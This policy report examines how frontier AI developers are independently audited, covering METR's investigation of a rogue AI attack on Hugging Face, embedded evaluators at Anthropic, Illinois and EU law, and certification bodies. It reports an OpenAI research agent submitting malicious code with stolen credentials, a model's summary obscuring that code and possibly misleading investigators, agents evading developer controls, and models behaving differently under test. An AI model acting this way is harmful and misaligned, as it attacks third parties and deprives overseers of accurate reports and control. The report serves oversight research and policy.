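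The team therefore delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that the code was malicious. METR caught this and several other errors, but could not rule out that the model had misled it elsewhere. The analysis used about $400,000 of free credits, or roughly $22,000 for each person-day on site, so budgets for such investigations need to cover computing as well as salaries.

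The agreed scope excluded several questions the public might most want answered, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the intruders got and how training had produced the behaviour. METR could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. METR has since called for deeper access after incidents. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

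OpenAI published its own account on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen this account beforehand and did not check its claims. Readers could easily have assumed that the outside investigation also confirmed OpenAI's account.

METR also acknowledged that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this concern affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions. An assessor that refuses a developer's money can still depend on the developer's goodwill for access. A legal right to investigate would largely remove this problem, because a developer could not avoid scrutiny by withholding an invitation.

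### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting "embedded" evaluators, who have access comparable to an employee's and usually work in the developer's offices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same kind of access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not make the same commitment. Inspectors have long worked on site at nuclear plants, banks and meat producers, but they have a legal right to be there.

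On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It will try to make models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic conceded that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

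The choice drew attention because Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, though the company said pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that, to be independent, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

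Accenture probably passes the financial part of this test. Its revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be only 0.3% of the total. The operational part is harder to pass, because a consultancy whose engineers use Claude Code every day, and which may recommend it to clients, has a reason not to find the underlying model unsafe.

The October update also announced that METR had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have moved into Anthropic, which cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). They have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, but Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators'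 expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

These sums suggest that developers can afford far more assessment than they now receive. Anthropic's share of the Accenture partnership is at least $200 million a year. That would pay for about 450 people at the $443,000 per employee that the US audit regulator spends. By comparison, auditing ten frontier developers might cost about $56 million a year. However, Anthropic expects to spend the money on building capacity, which could include training and computing as well as assessments, and a developer that funds its own evaluators can withdraw the funding.

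Charnock and colleagues, mostly from the research organisation GovAI, recommend what an embedded assessment should cover as a minimum:

- Does the developer's monitoring cover everything important that its internal agents do, and does someone act on the warnings?
- Which restrictions apply to those agents, and can the agents get around them?
- Do the models stay aligned throughout training and use, and will the same methods work on more capable ones?

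They want evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Evaluators should see whatever the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see, and the developer should have to explain why it refuses a request. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response. Unresolved serious concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government if internal oversight failed.

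These terms are sensible, but little experience supports them. Charnock and colleagues rely mainly on the March pilot and the investigation at OpenAI, both short and narrow. The pilot shows that one insider can find real flaws quickly. It is weaker evidence of what happens after a year, when evaluators have made friends in the company and know which findings annoy their hosts. Embedded evaluators also see trade secrets unrelated to safety, so Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising the evaluators, limiting what they take away and making them wait before moving to a competitor.

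### Who decides what the public sees?

METR published two sets of findings about Anthropic within three weeks, under different terms. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered part of the company's August 2026 risk report. According to the review, Anthropic could have vetoed it entirely but removed nothing. The reviewers had agreed to this veto right before the October update.

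The second set came from an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in which METR had much deeper access. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

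| Assessment | Evidence METR had | Developer's control over the report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI break-in, August | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, interviews | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Anthropic, misaligned behaviour, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Anthropic, research speed, 5 November | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic could remove non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

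So the assessment with the deepest access gave the public the least chance to check the evidence. That is partly unavoidable, because a reviewer with deep access sees more confidential information than one who sees only a polished risk report.

The redactions matter more because METR and Anthropic disagreed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator that can publish such a disagreement has some independence. Outsiders still cannot tell who is right, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

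Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, argued before this assessment that the evidence itself should be public. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science could support it. A financial auditor can give a brief opinion because accountants agree on how to measure a profit. Nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to take control, so if assessors publish an opinion without the evidence, the public has to trust their judgement and other researchers cannot improve the method.

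Anthropic's concern is reasonable too. If details of how it automates research would help a competitor do the same, publishing them could increase the risk METR was studying. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and have the evaluator report whether the redactions affect its conclusions. METR could report this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader category than Charnock and colleagues would allow. A government body with the right to read the full report could judge whether each redaction was necessary.

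### What the laws require

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Its annual audit has no equivalent in California or New York, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

The Illinois law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates. From 1 January 2028, they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping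 human control.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. The audit provision requires no licence, accreditation or state approval, so the developer is the first to decide whether an auditor qualifies.

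The Act's list of definitions does not include "financial interest". Accenture could probably audit Anthropic if the term covers only shares, but probably not if it also covers major commercial partnerships.

The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the requirements and whether its internal controls work. Each developer writes its own framework, so two companies could set very different risk limits and both pass, as they can under ISO/IEC 42001. But the same part of the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a demanding auditor could test whether the developer's public claims are true. A less demanding auditor might only read the policies and interview a few managers.

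The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though it may require the auditor to read them on site and forbid note-taking or copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but they could make it impossible to analyse large records, such as those from the Hugging Face break-in, unless the developer also provides computing on site.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. These officials can also request access to the report, but the developer can still make the permitted redactions. The audit provision therefore does not guarantee that anyone in government will see the whole report, though another provision addresses the possibility that officials will obtain an unredacted copy.

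Illinois also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The shorter deadline might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. If nobody is hurt and no catastrophe follows, an incident counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

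A developer that fails to get the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation, according to Levi and colleagues. For a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $80 billion takes in that much in about seven minutes, so the threat to its reputation probably matters more than the fine.

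The EU has stronger sanctions. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $80 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $2.4 billion. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The experts need relevant scientific or technical expertise and must be independent of all AI providers. This is stricter than the rule in Illinois, where an auditor could have close ties to a competitor. The Commission can also require the provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market.

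These powers may not cover everything that worries overseers. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the AI Act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. The AI Office could ask about the released model that took part, but its right to examine the research model is less clear.

The EU's code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test those models, but the EU does not require a regular audit of the whole company. The code makes an exception if the developer has searched early and publicly for such evaluators and found none. This is practical while evaluators are scarce, but it means a shortage reduces the requirement instead of delaying the model.

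Congress has not passed a comparable law. The FRONTIER AI Act is still a bill and the Great American AI Act is only a draft, so neither yet gives any organisation the authority to audit a developer. Companies have signed a White House accord on superintelligence, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but this pledge does not establish who is qualified to do that work. Illinois acted even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers. A federal law could therefore remove or change the requirement after an assessor has hired staff for 2028.

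### Demand and supply

Nobody has published an official list of the developers that Illinois will cover. If the law covers ten, the state will need ten audits a year. At 600 person-days each, the middle assumption used earlier, the audits would occupy about 38 assessors. The six-monthly assessments in the FRONTIER AI Act would double this to about 75.

Illinois can probably find enough auditors who meet its legal definition. A large accountancy firm knows how to examine internal controls, and it could hire METR, Apollo Research or individual specialists for their knowledge of frontier safety. It might qualify after only a few such contracts. But the specialists might not have enough time, or enough influence over the audit's conclusion.

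Embedded assessment needs more people. METR placed six people at Anthropic, and placing six at each of ten developers would take 60, close to the earlier estimate of 63 assessors for audits and release reviews together. But METR's first assessment under the new terms concentrated on how much AI was speeding up research. If monitoring, agents' permissions and alignment each needed a team of six at every developer, the total would be 180.

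Very few existing teams have worked inside a frontier developer. METR has done so at Anthropic and then, with help from Redwood Research, at OpenAI. Accenture is only beginning. The public institutes have relevant experience, but they have other duties, and a government might not want its staff to sign a private company's compliance audit. Apollo Research and SecureBio could cover particular risks, though neither specialises in examining a whole company.

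Protecting developers' secrets would further reduce the supply of evaluators. If each evaluator spent a year at one developer and then had to wait six months before entering a competitor's offices, only two-thirds of them would be available at any time, so filling 60 places would take 90 people. The other 30 could analyse published models or train new evaluators while they waited, but someone would have to pay them.

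## Which parts of the capacity carry over from products to frontier AI?

Very few teams have worked inside a frontier developer, but Europe has 52 notified bodies for medical devices, which already have trained auditors, insurance and rules against conflicts of interest. Under the assumptions in the worked example below, one of their medical-AI teams could do just under a third of an annual frontier audit immediately and about two-thirds after training. The remaining third is mainly testing what the model can do, where skilled people are scarcest.

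### The case for reuse

Institutions take a long time to build. The EU needed about seven years to get back to roughly 50 notified bodies for medical devices. If a government started building a frontier audit system in 2027 and took as long, it would finish in 2034. At the 2024 pace, developers would have released about 23 more major models by then.

Much of a certifier's work is also the same whatever it certifies. Any certifier must avoid assessing its own advice, sample a client's records, follow up incidents, keep files confidential and have someone who took no part in the assessment make the final decision.

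Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, made an early argument for relying on existing institutions to influence how companies develop AI. International standards bodies had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries, and treaties, procurement rules and market pressure could help enforce AI standards once they existed.

In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) reviewed seven certification programmes and proposals. They rated each type of certification partly on how closely a certificate matches what its holder does. Third-party certification of organisations scored high on this measure because auditors can use established methods, but only medium on feasibility because it would still need new methods specific to AI. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and several of the programmes had barely started. Malta's had not yet received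 an application.

Later reports took a similar view of generative AI. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) concluded that many of the necessary parts were in place, including trusted certifiers of complex IT, and that the fundamentals of certification still worked. It also found too few experts, weak demand and doubts about whether the standards were ready. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) proposed certification and assurance as a "unifying layer" between different countries' rules. The reports are not fully independent, because Craig Shank, who chaired the working group, and Phillip Dawson of Armilla AI contributed to both. Brundage and colleagues (2026) called for frontier auditors to quickly adopt good practice from more mature industries.

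These sources mostly argue from analogy, and none reports a trial in which product assessors examined a frontier developer. They make a convincing case that the general skills of running an audit carry over, but a much weaker case that skills in testing models do.

### The case against

EU law separates certifying AI systems from overseeing frontier AI. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's timeline. Notified bodies assess some of the systems, while the AI Office supervises the models. Shortly before the Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Placing six evaluators at each of ten developers would take 60 people. The unit could presumably use help, but the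 outside experts it appoints must be independent of AI providers. A notified body that earns its fees from makers of medical AI might not qualify.

Cihon also noted that the argument for existing institutions is weaker for basic research. Companies adopt many standards because customers want them, but customers rarely ask how a developer conducts such research. No buyer would have asked for a certificate for the unreleased research model in the Hugging Face break-in.

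A familiar certificate could also mislead people. Cihon and colleagues thought using notified bodies for high-risk AI would be convenient, but warned that the bodies lacked AI expertise and might issue merely symbolic certificates. Suppose a frontier developer advertises a certificate from a company whose mark customers know from lifts. The audit may have been honest and competent but covered only how the developer handles incidents. Customers could still assume that someone had tested the model as thoroughly as an engineer tests a lift's brakes. Stating the AI Assurance Level and listing what the auditors did not test would help, though many customers would see only the mark.

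Cihon and colleagues doubted that certification would work for AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in many domains, because people might be unable to make the corrections a certifier called for. If so, certification could be useful only during development, while people were still in control. That is a reason to examine developers' internal work early, which product certifiers rarely do.

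### People: partly

Four of the seven roles in an assessment team transfer well: the quality-system auditor, the lawyer, the statistician and the lead assessor. A machine-learning evaluator or security tester who has worked on medical images would need much more retraining. They may know how to alter a scan so that an AI tool misses a collapsed lung, but may never have tried to get an agent to break out of a test environment.

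Domain expertise hardly carries over. A radiologist cannot judge whether a model's instructions would help someone make a dangerous virus, and would need years to learn how.

Personal certificates are of limited help. Cihon and colleagues rated the certification of individuals low because AI methods change quickly and proof of knowledge goes out of date. A 2024 certificate in testing image software would be weak evidence that its holder could test an agent in 2027.

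The main uncertainty is how long retraining takes. Groves and colleagues asked practitioners how much the skills overlap but did not follow any assessors as they changed fields.

### Methods and standards: largely for audits, hardly for tests

Procedures for auditing an organisation carry over largely unchanged. An auditor who can trace a hospital's complaint through a device maker's records could also trace a warning about a frontier developer's internal agents through that developer's records.

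Incident reporting also has well-established models. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to mandatory reporting in aviation and the monitoring of side effects after drugs go on sale. Frontier developers can copy the deadlines, investigations and follow-up, but they need a new definition of an incident. A patient's injury is an obvious reason to file a report, but an agent getting around a control may also be a serious warning, even if nobody is hurt.

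Rules for handling secrets carry over too. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share confidential information with product-testing laboratories. Kalkar and colleagues want the body that designates assessors to check the assessors' physical security and cybersecurity, and suggest limits on what assessors can copy or keep. Frontier AI would need stronger protection, because a stolen model without its safeguards could help someone carry out an attack, while a leaked file on the X-ray tool might help a competitor.

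Test methods hardly carry over, because frontier AI has no single intended use and no accepted equivalent of a miss rate. Standards for testing frontier AI are also difficult to write. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who praised the international standards bodies' reputation and procedures but doubted that they could keep up with the technology. Roberts and Ziosi concluded that these bodies should cover well-established "trailing-edge" issues and leave "leading-edge" technical ones to specialist partners. Their case study was bias in language models, but extrapolating to tests for cyberattacks or scheming seems reasonable, because methods for those tests are even less settled.

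A standards body could already specify how evaluators should record the model version, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. It should probably wait before requiring every evaluator to use the same hacking exercise. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a certification programme could end automatically unless experts update its criteria, so an old test would not stay compulsory just because nobody had reviewed it.

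### Authorised bodies: hardly in the EU, partly in the United States

A notified body cannot extend its designation to frontier models, because the AI Act's list of codes has none for a general-purpose model on its own. Accreditation is more flexible. France's accreditor could in principle assess a frontier testing laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for laboratories, but that would not give the laboratory's reports any special legal force. Accreditation could also add to false reassurance, since a laboratory can follow a method carefully even if the method does not support the laboratory's conclusions.

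US law allows more reuse. California's IVO designation covers any AI model, so a device certifier could apply and reuse its evidence of independence and quality control, though it would still have to show relevant technical expertise. In Illinois, a certifier would need no state approval, but one that had worked only on medical devices would first have to hire experts in frontier safety.

Kalkar and colleagues think any designation should cover defined categories of work. In their example, an IVO approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms should not automatically be allowed to assess cyber capabilities. Under that rule, an existing body would have a shorter application for frontier work, but it would still have to pass a separate competence test.

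### Money: hardly

Manufacturers pay notified bodies to assess particular products. A company that makes X-ray software would reasonably object if its fees paid for a laboratory that tests whether chatbots can help with cyberattacks. A levy on frontier developers would not normally pay for device assessments either.

Under the European Union's amendments, the AI Office can recover the cost of supervising certain AI systems only from companies it finds in breach of the rules. If it investigates a company and finds no breach, taxpayers pay. This is a poor way to fund routine audits, because the office would collect less money as more developers followed the rules.

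Product certification and frontier oversight could share some overheads. Suppose a certifier spends €1 million a year on insurance, legal advice and quality control, and a fifth of its work is for frontier developers. If those developers paid a fifth of the overheads, device makers would save €200,000 a year. But auditing each developer would cost €1.2 million, assuming 600 person-days at €2,000 a day, so the saving is small compared with the new money required.

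### Access and legal powers: partly

Inspection powers have carried over most clearly so far, though between laws rather than between certifiers. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office the powers of a product-safety inspector over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A chatbot could be covered, but AI in medical devices and other regulated products is not. Officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. They can also fine a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily income for each day it refuses. For a developer with an income of $80 billion a year, that is up to about $11 million a day.

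Some of the wording came from product law, along with some of its limits. Officials can enter only premises in the EU, while much frontier research takes place in the United States. The AI Act also generally excludes research done before a system reaches the market. The new powers could therefore help officials investigate a public chatbot but might not cover an agent that only the developer's own staff use.

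A notified body's strongest power, refusing a certificate, does not carry over. A frontier auditor in Illinois can only report that the developer failed.

### A notified-body team at a frontier developer

Suppose an experienced medical-AI team from a notified body carries out one annual frontier audit, which takes 600 person-days under the earlier middle assumption. The split of those days between tasks is also an assumption. "Not at all" means the team would have to bring in specialists.

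| Task | Person-days | Could the team do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the audit, check conflicts of interest, control confidential files | 40 | Now |
| Sample release records and interview staff to see whether they followed the safety procedure | 90 | Now |
| Follow incidents from the first warning to the correction | 50 | Now |
| Compare the safety framework with the law and the developer's public claims | 50 | After training |
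| Review the developer's test reports for small samples, leaked questions and missing thresholds | 60 | After training |
| Check what internal agents may do and whether anyone acts on warnings about them | 60 | After training |
| Write the conclusion and answer the developer's objections | 40 | After training |
| Find out how far the model can carry out cyberattacks or act without supervision | 90 | Not at all |
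| Attack the safeguards and the monitoring system | 60 | Not at all |
| Judge whether the model's answers would help someone build a weapon | 30 | Not at all |
| Look inside the model for signs of deception | 30 | Not at all |

The team could do 180 of the audit's 600 days of work now (30%) and 390 after training (65%). Specialists would have to do the other 210. The team's radiologist would have little to do unless the audit also covered medical advice.

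If the audit left out the four specialist tasks, the same team could do 46% of it immediately and all of it after training. More of the capacity therefore appears to carry over when the audit is shallower. This matters in Illinois, where the law largely lets the auditor decide how deep the audit goes. A notified body could truthfully say it was nearly ready for an audit without those tasks, and a legislator might take this to mean it was nearly ready to test frontier models.

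For ten developers, the retrained teams would do 3,900 days' work a year, equivalent to about 24 full-time assessors. Specialists would do 2,100 days, equivalent to about 13. The saving is considerable, but it would take the 24 assessors away from product work. In the same time, they could have completed 97 full product assessments, nearly a quarter of the 400 a year in the middle case for products.

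The effect on devices might be smaller now, because notified bodies cut staff in 2025 and some experienced auditors may be available. A frontier scheme could hire them without lengthening the queue for device assessments, at least until demand recovered.

### The evaluation boundary

Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only within its "evaluation boundary", the conditions the assessors examined. The boundary specifies the system's version, purpose, users, data, connected tools and safeguards, and anything the assessors left out.

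Suppose the X-ray company adds a general-purpose language model that drafts the radiologist's report. A notified body tests version 3 of the model on 1,000 chest X-ray reports in French and finds serious errors in 1% of the drafts. A radiologist corrects and signs every report, and the model has no internet access. The boundary covers this arrangement, so someone has to review the finding again if a hospital starts sending reports without a radiologist's signature or the company switches to version 4. The 1% error rate also doesn't show whether the same model would help a stranger write malicious software.

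Reusing a finding therefore differs from reusing the capacity that produced it. The notified body's statistician could also plan the malicious-software test, and its computers could run the prompts and store the answers. A security specialist would have to design the tasks, and the result would apply only within its own boundary. The rule doesn't prevent one organisation from doing both tests if it has the right people.

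The rule is compatible with the proposal to audit frontier developers as whole companies if auditors define carefully what each finding covers. Kalkar and colleagues say that findings should not apply to a developer "in the abstract", but auditors could still report, for instance, that staff followed the release procedure for all five models released in 2027, which is a finding about the company but not a general verdict that it is safe.

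Kalkar and colleagues say a finding should not transfer "automatically", which allows an assessor to reuse evidence after checking that it applies. Suppose 50 medical products use the same language model, and each notified body would need 30 days to study how the developer trained it. Separate studies would take 1,500 days. One shared study and a five-day check for each product would take 280 days. But a mistake in the shared study could affect all 50 products, so it would be worth using some of the 1,220 days saved to have a second team repeat it.

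### Transfers so far

Accenture's work for Anthropic is the clearest case of a large general firm entering frontier evaluation. Its AI specialists at Faculty lead the work, which suggests that a firm can enter the field faster than its other employees can adapt their skills to it. But Accenture is a consultancy, so its experience may be a poor guide to how a device certifier would manage.

Product-testing companies have shown interest in testing frontier AI. An employee of UL Solutions, a safety certification company, co-authored Brundage and colleagues' proposal, which states that authorship does not imply an employer's endorsement. In Germany, the association of the TÜV inspection companies and the TÜV AI.Lab have called for independent tests of frontier AI. TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* also calls for building up the competence to do them, so the association does not seem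 to think that existing expertise is enough. Its members have a reason to want the tests because they could sell them. Neither example shows that a product certifier has completed a frontier audit.

Device certifiers are moving from ordinary medical devices to medical AI, a smaller step than moving to frontier AI. In *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB examined how they could be authorised for this work. By 2026 it thought a completely new designation under the AI Act might be unavoidable. Governments have also been slow to prepare. In July 2026, as Germany's law to implement the Act cleared the upper house of parliament, TÜV-Verband called in *KI-MIG* for the authorities to build up their oversight quickly. If certifiers find it this hard to add AI to products they already know, moving to frontier models will probably be harder.

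### From frontier AI back to products

Skills may carry over better from frontier AI to some products than the other way round. A hospital assistant built on a general-purpose model shares many of that model's weaknesses, so a frontier security tester could attack it with the same methods. The tester might discover, for example, that hidden text in a patient's letter makes the assistant recommend the wrong dose. The tester would still need a doctor to judge the danger and an auditor to deal with the medical rules. Frontier skills would be much less useful for a simple X-ray tool that only flags collapsed lungs.

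Frontier evaluators also know that a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A notified body that has tested only conventional software might not check for this when a manufacturer starts using a general-purpose model.

Even without an EU designation, an evaluator such as METR could work on products as a notified body's subcontractor. BSI's use of the Japanese company Citadel AI shows that certifiers are willing to bring in outside AI expertise, but it is unclear how many frontier specialists have moved into product work. Such contracts can be confidential, so a lack of public examples would be weak evidence that few have. Pay may discourage the move, since frontier developers can afford higher fees than most device makers.

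Access to information about the underlying model could help product assessors even if no frontier evaluators move into product assessment. The amended AI Act requires the supplier of a model used in a high-risk system to agree in writing on what information and technical access it will provide. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. Kalkar and colleagues would go further by requiring developers to share information directly with the IVOs that evaluate deployed systems.

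They describe how a lack of such access hampered audits of Michigan's unemployment agency. The agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to answer requests for data about its algorithmic system, and when the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to supply it completely, reliably and on time. A hospital that used a frontier model could have the same difficulty, because it cannot give a notified body records that only the developer holds.

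## How could assessment bodies be organised to serve both?

Assessing an AI assistant for hospitals that is built on a frontier model requires assessors who understand hospitals and assessors who can get records from the model's developer. A government could employ both kinds of assessor in one public agency. It could leave hospitals to the health regulator and set up a technical centre for all its regulators to share. Or it could license private assessors and supervise them.

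| | One public agency | Sector regulators with a shared technical centre | Licensed private assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow to set up and staff | Fast for products that regulators already cover, slower for frontier developers | Fast where suitable firms exist, once the state has written the licensing rules |
| Expertise | Everyone's knowledge in one place, if pay rules allow good recruitment | Strong on each product's use; only the centre knows frontier models well | Market salaries attract specialists, but quality varies |
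| Independence | Needs no fees from developers, but politicians control its budget | The same, with budgets spread over several bodies | Weak if developers choose their assessor |
| Risk of capture | Lobbyists have a single target | Each regulator may grow too close to its own industry | Assessors may compete to be lenient |

A single agency would learn fastest. If its frontier team found a way around a model's safeguards, it could warn the colleagues assessing the hospital assistant the same day, without negotiating a confidentiality agreement. But in Europe the agency would have to duplicate or replace 52 notified bodies that already know how to assess medical devices.

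The Office of Evaluation Sciences was a small central team in the US government that designed and ran evaluations of public programmes for many agencies. It filled key posts with experts on temporary assignment. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) reports that the office completed more than 120 evaluations from 2015 onwards but no longer exists under the second Trump administration. Its record shows that a shared centre can work, though it did not test AI models for dangerous abilities.

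A shared centre for AI would also need legal powers of its own. The health regulator can demand records about a hospital's AI assistant, but no sector regulator covers an unreleased research agent that evades its developer's controls. If the centre could only advise other regulators, there might be no one with the authority to investigate that agent.

### Regulatory markets

The best-known plan for licensing private assessors comes from Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who first published it as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to settle questions such as what counts as discrimination.

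Under this plan, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators get a licence by showing that their methods achieve it. Every car company must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which one and switch later. The regulator might analyse data from the cars and require changes to their software. A regulator can lose its licence if its clients' cars have too many accidents. Regulators therefore compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence is supposed to stop them from attracting clients by being lenient.

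Hadfield and Clark also want to move some of frontier developers' red-teaming into this market. Their licensing method suits cars better than frontier AI, because car accidents are common enough to count. Suppose a careless regulator oversees three frontier developers, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The government would wait about 33 years on average for the first catastrophe, and by then it would be far too late to learn that the regulator was careless. Instead, the government could test regulators directly. Hadfield and Clark suggest this for drones, where officials could try to break into the systems a regulator oversees. For frontier AI, officials could plant faults in a model and see which regulators find them.

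How the government pays private regulators also matters. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a game-theory model to compare two kinds of payment. In their model, paying regulators only for the violations they catch is self-defeating. If companies see that their regulator tests well, they behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. It then stops investing in good tests, and companies cut corners again. Bova and colleagues recommend always paying regulators unless the government finds they missed a violation they should have caught.

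This works only if the government can find violations that the private regulators miss. Suppose it pays a regulator $2 million for each company overseen, and good testing costs $1 million. A regulator that tests well keeps $1 million, while one that spends nothing on testing keeps the full $2 million unless the government discovers its client's violation. Poor testing is therefore more profitable unless the government discovers more than half of such violations. So a government that licenses private regulators still has to employ its own experts.

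In Bova and colleagues' model, regulatory markets reduced risk with less overregulation than direct government regulation. But they assumed 50 AI companies that could all see how good their regulator was. There are few frontier developers, so several competing regulators might not survive on frontier work alone. Letting them assess products as well would give them more business.

The main criticism is that developers would choose their own assessors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital when they judge a developer's safety. However, insurers have little reason to worry about losses above the policy's limit. A pooled fund that assigns assessors would address the conflict of interest more directly, but it would remove developers' freedom to switch regulators, which Hadfield and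 Clark rely on to keep costs down.

A certificate that protects developers in court would make a lenient assessor even more attractive to them. The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The legislature later dropped the immunity provision.

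American courts may also limit what private regulators can do. FINRA, a private body, regulates US stockbrokers under government supervision. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA had exceeded its authority by expelling a firm without adequate government oversight. A private AI regulator could avoid this problem by recommending serious penalties and leaving the decision to a public agency.

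### What nine other industries do

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024 AIES conference on AI and ethics) examines how nine industries divide auditing between public and private bodies. The cases, mostly American, are civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, electricity networks and government contractors.

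They compared the industries on seven criteria:

- how uncertain the risks are
- how badly outsiders could be harmed
- how much the public cares
- how large and concentrated the industry is
- how costly it is to verify a company's claims
- how sensitive the information is
- how rare the auditors' skills are

Some of the measures were crude, such as the number of Google News results for public concern and salaries for how rare a skill is.

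Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were serious, claims were hard to verify and a few companies dominated the market, as in nuclear cybersecurity. Private bodies did most of the auditing of radio devices and company accounts, where there is far more to audit and each failure does less harm.

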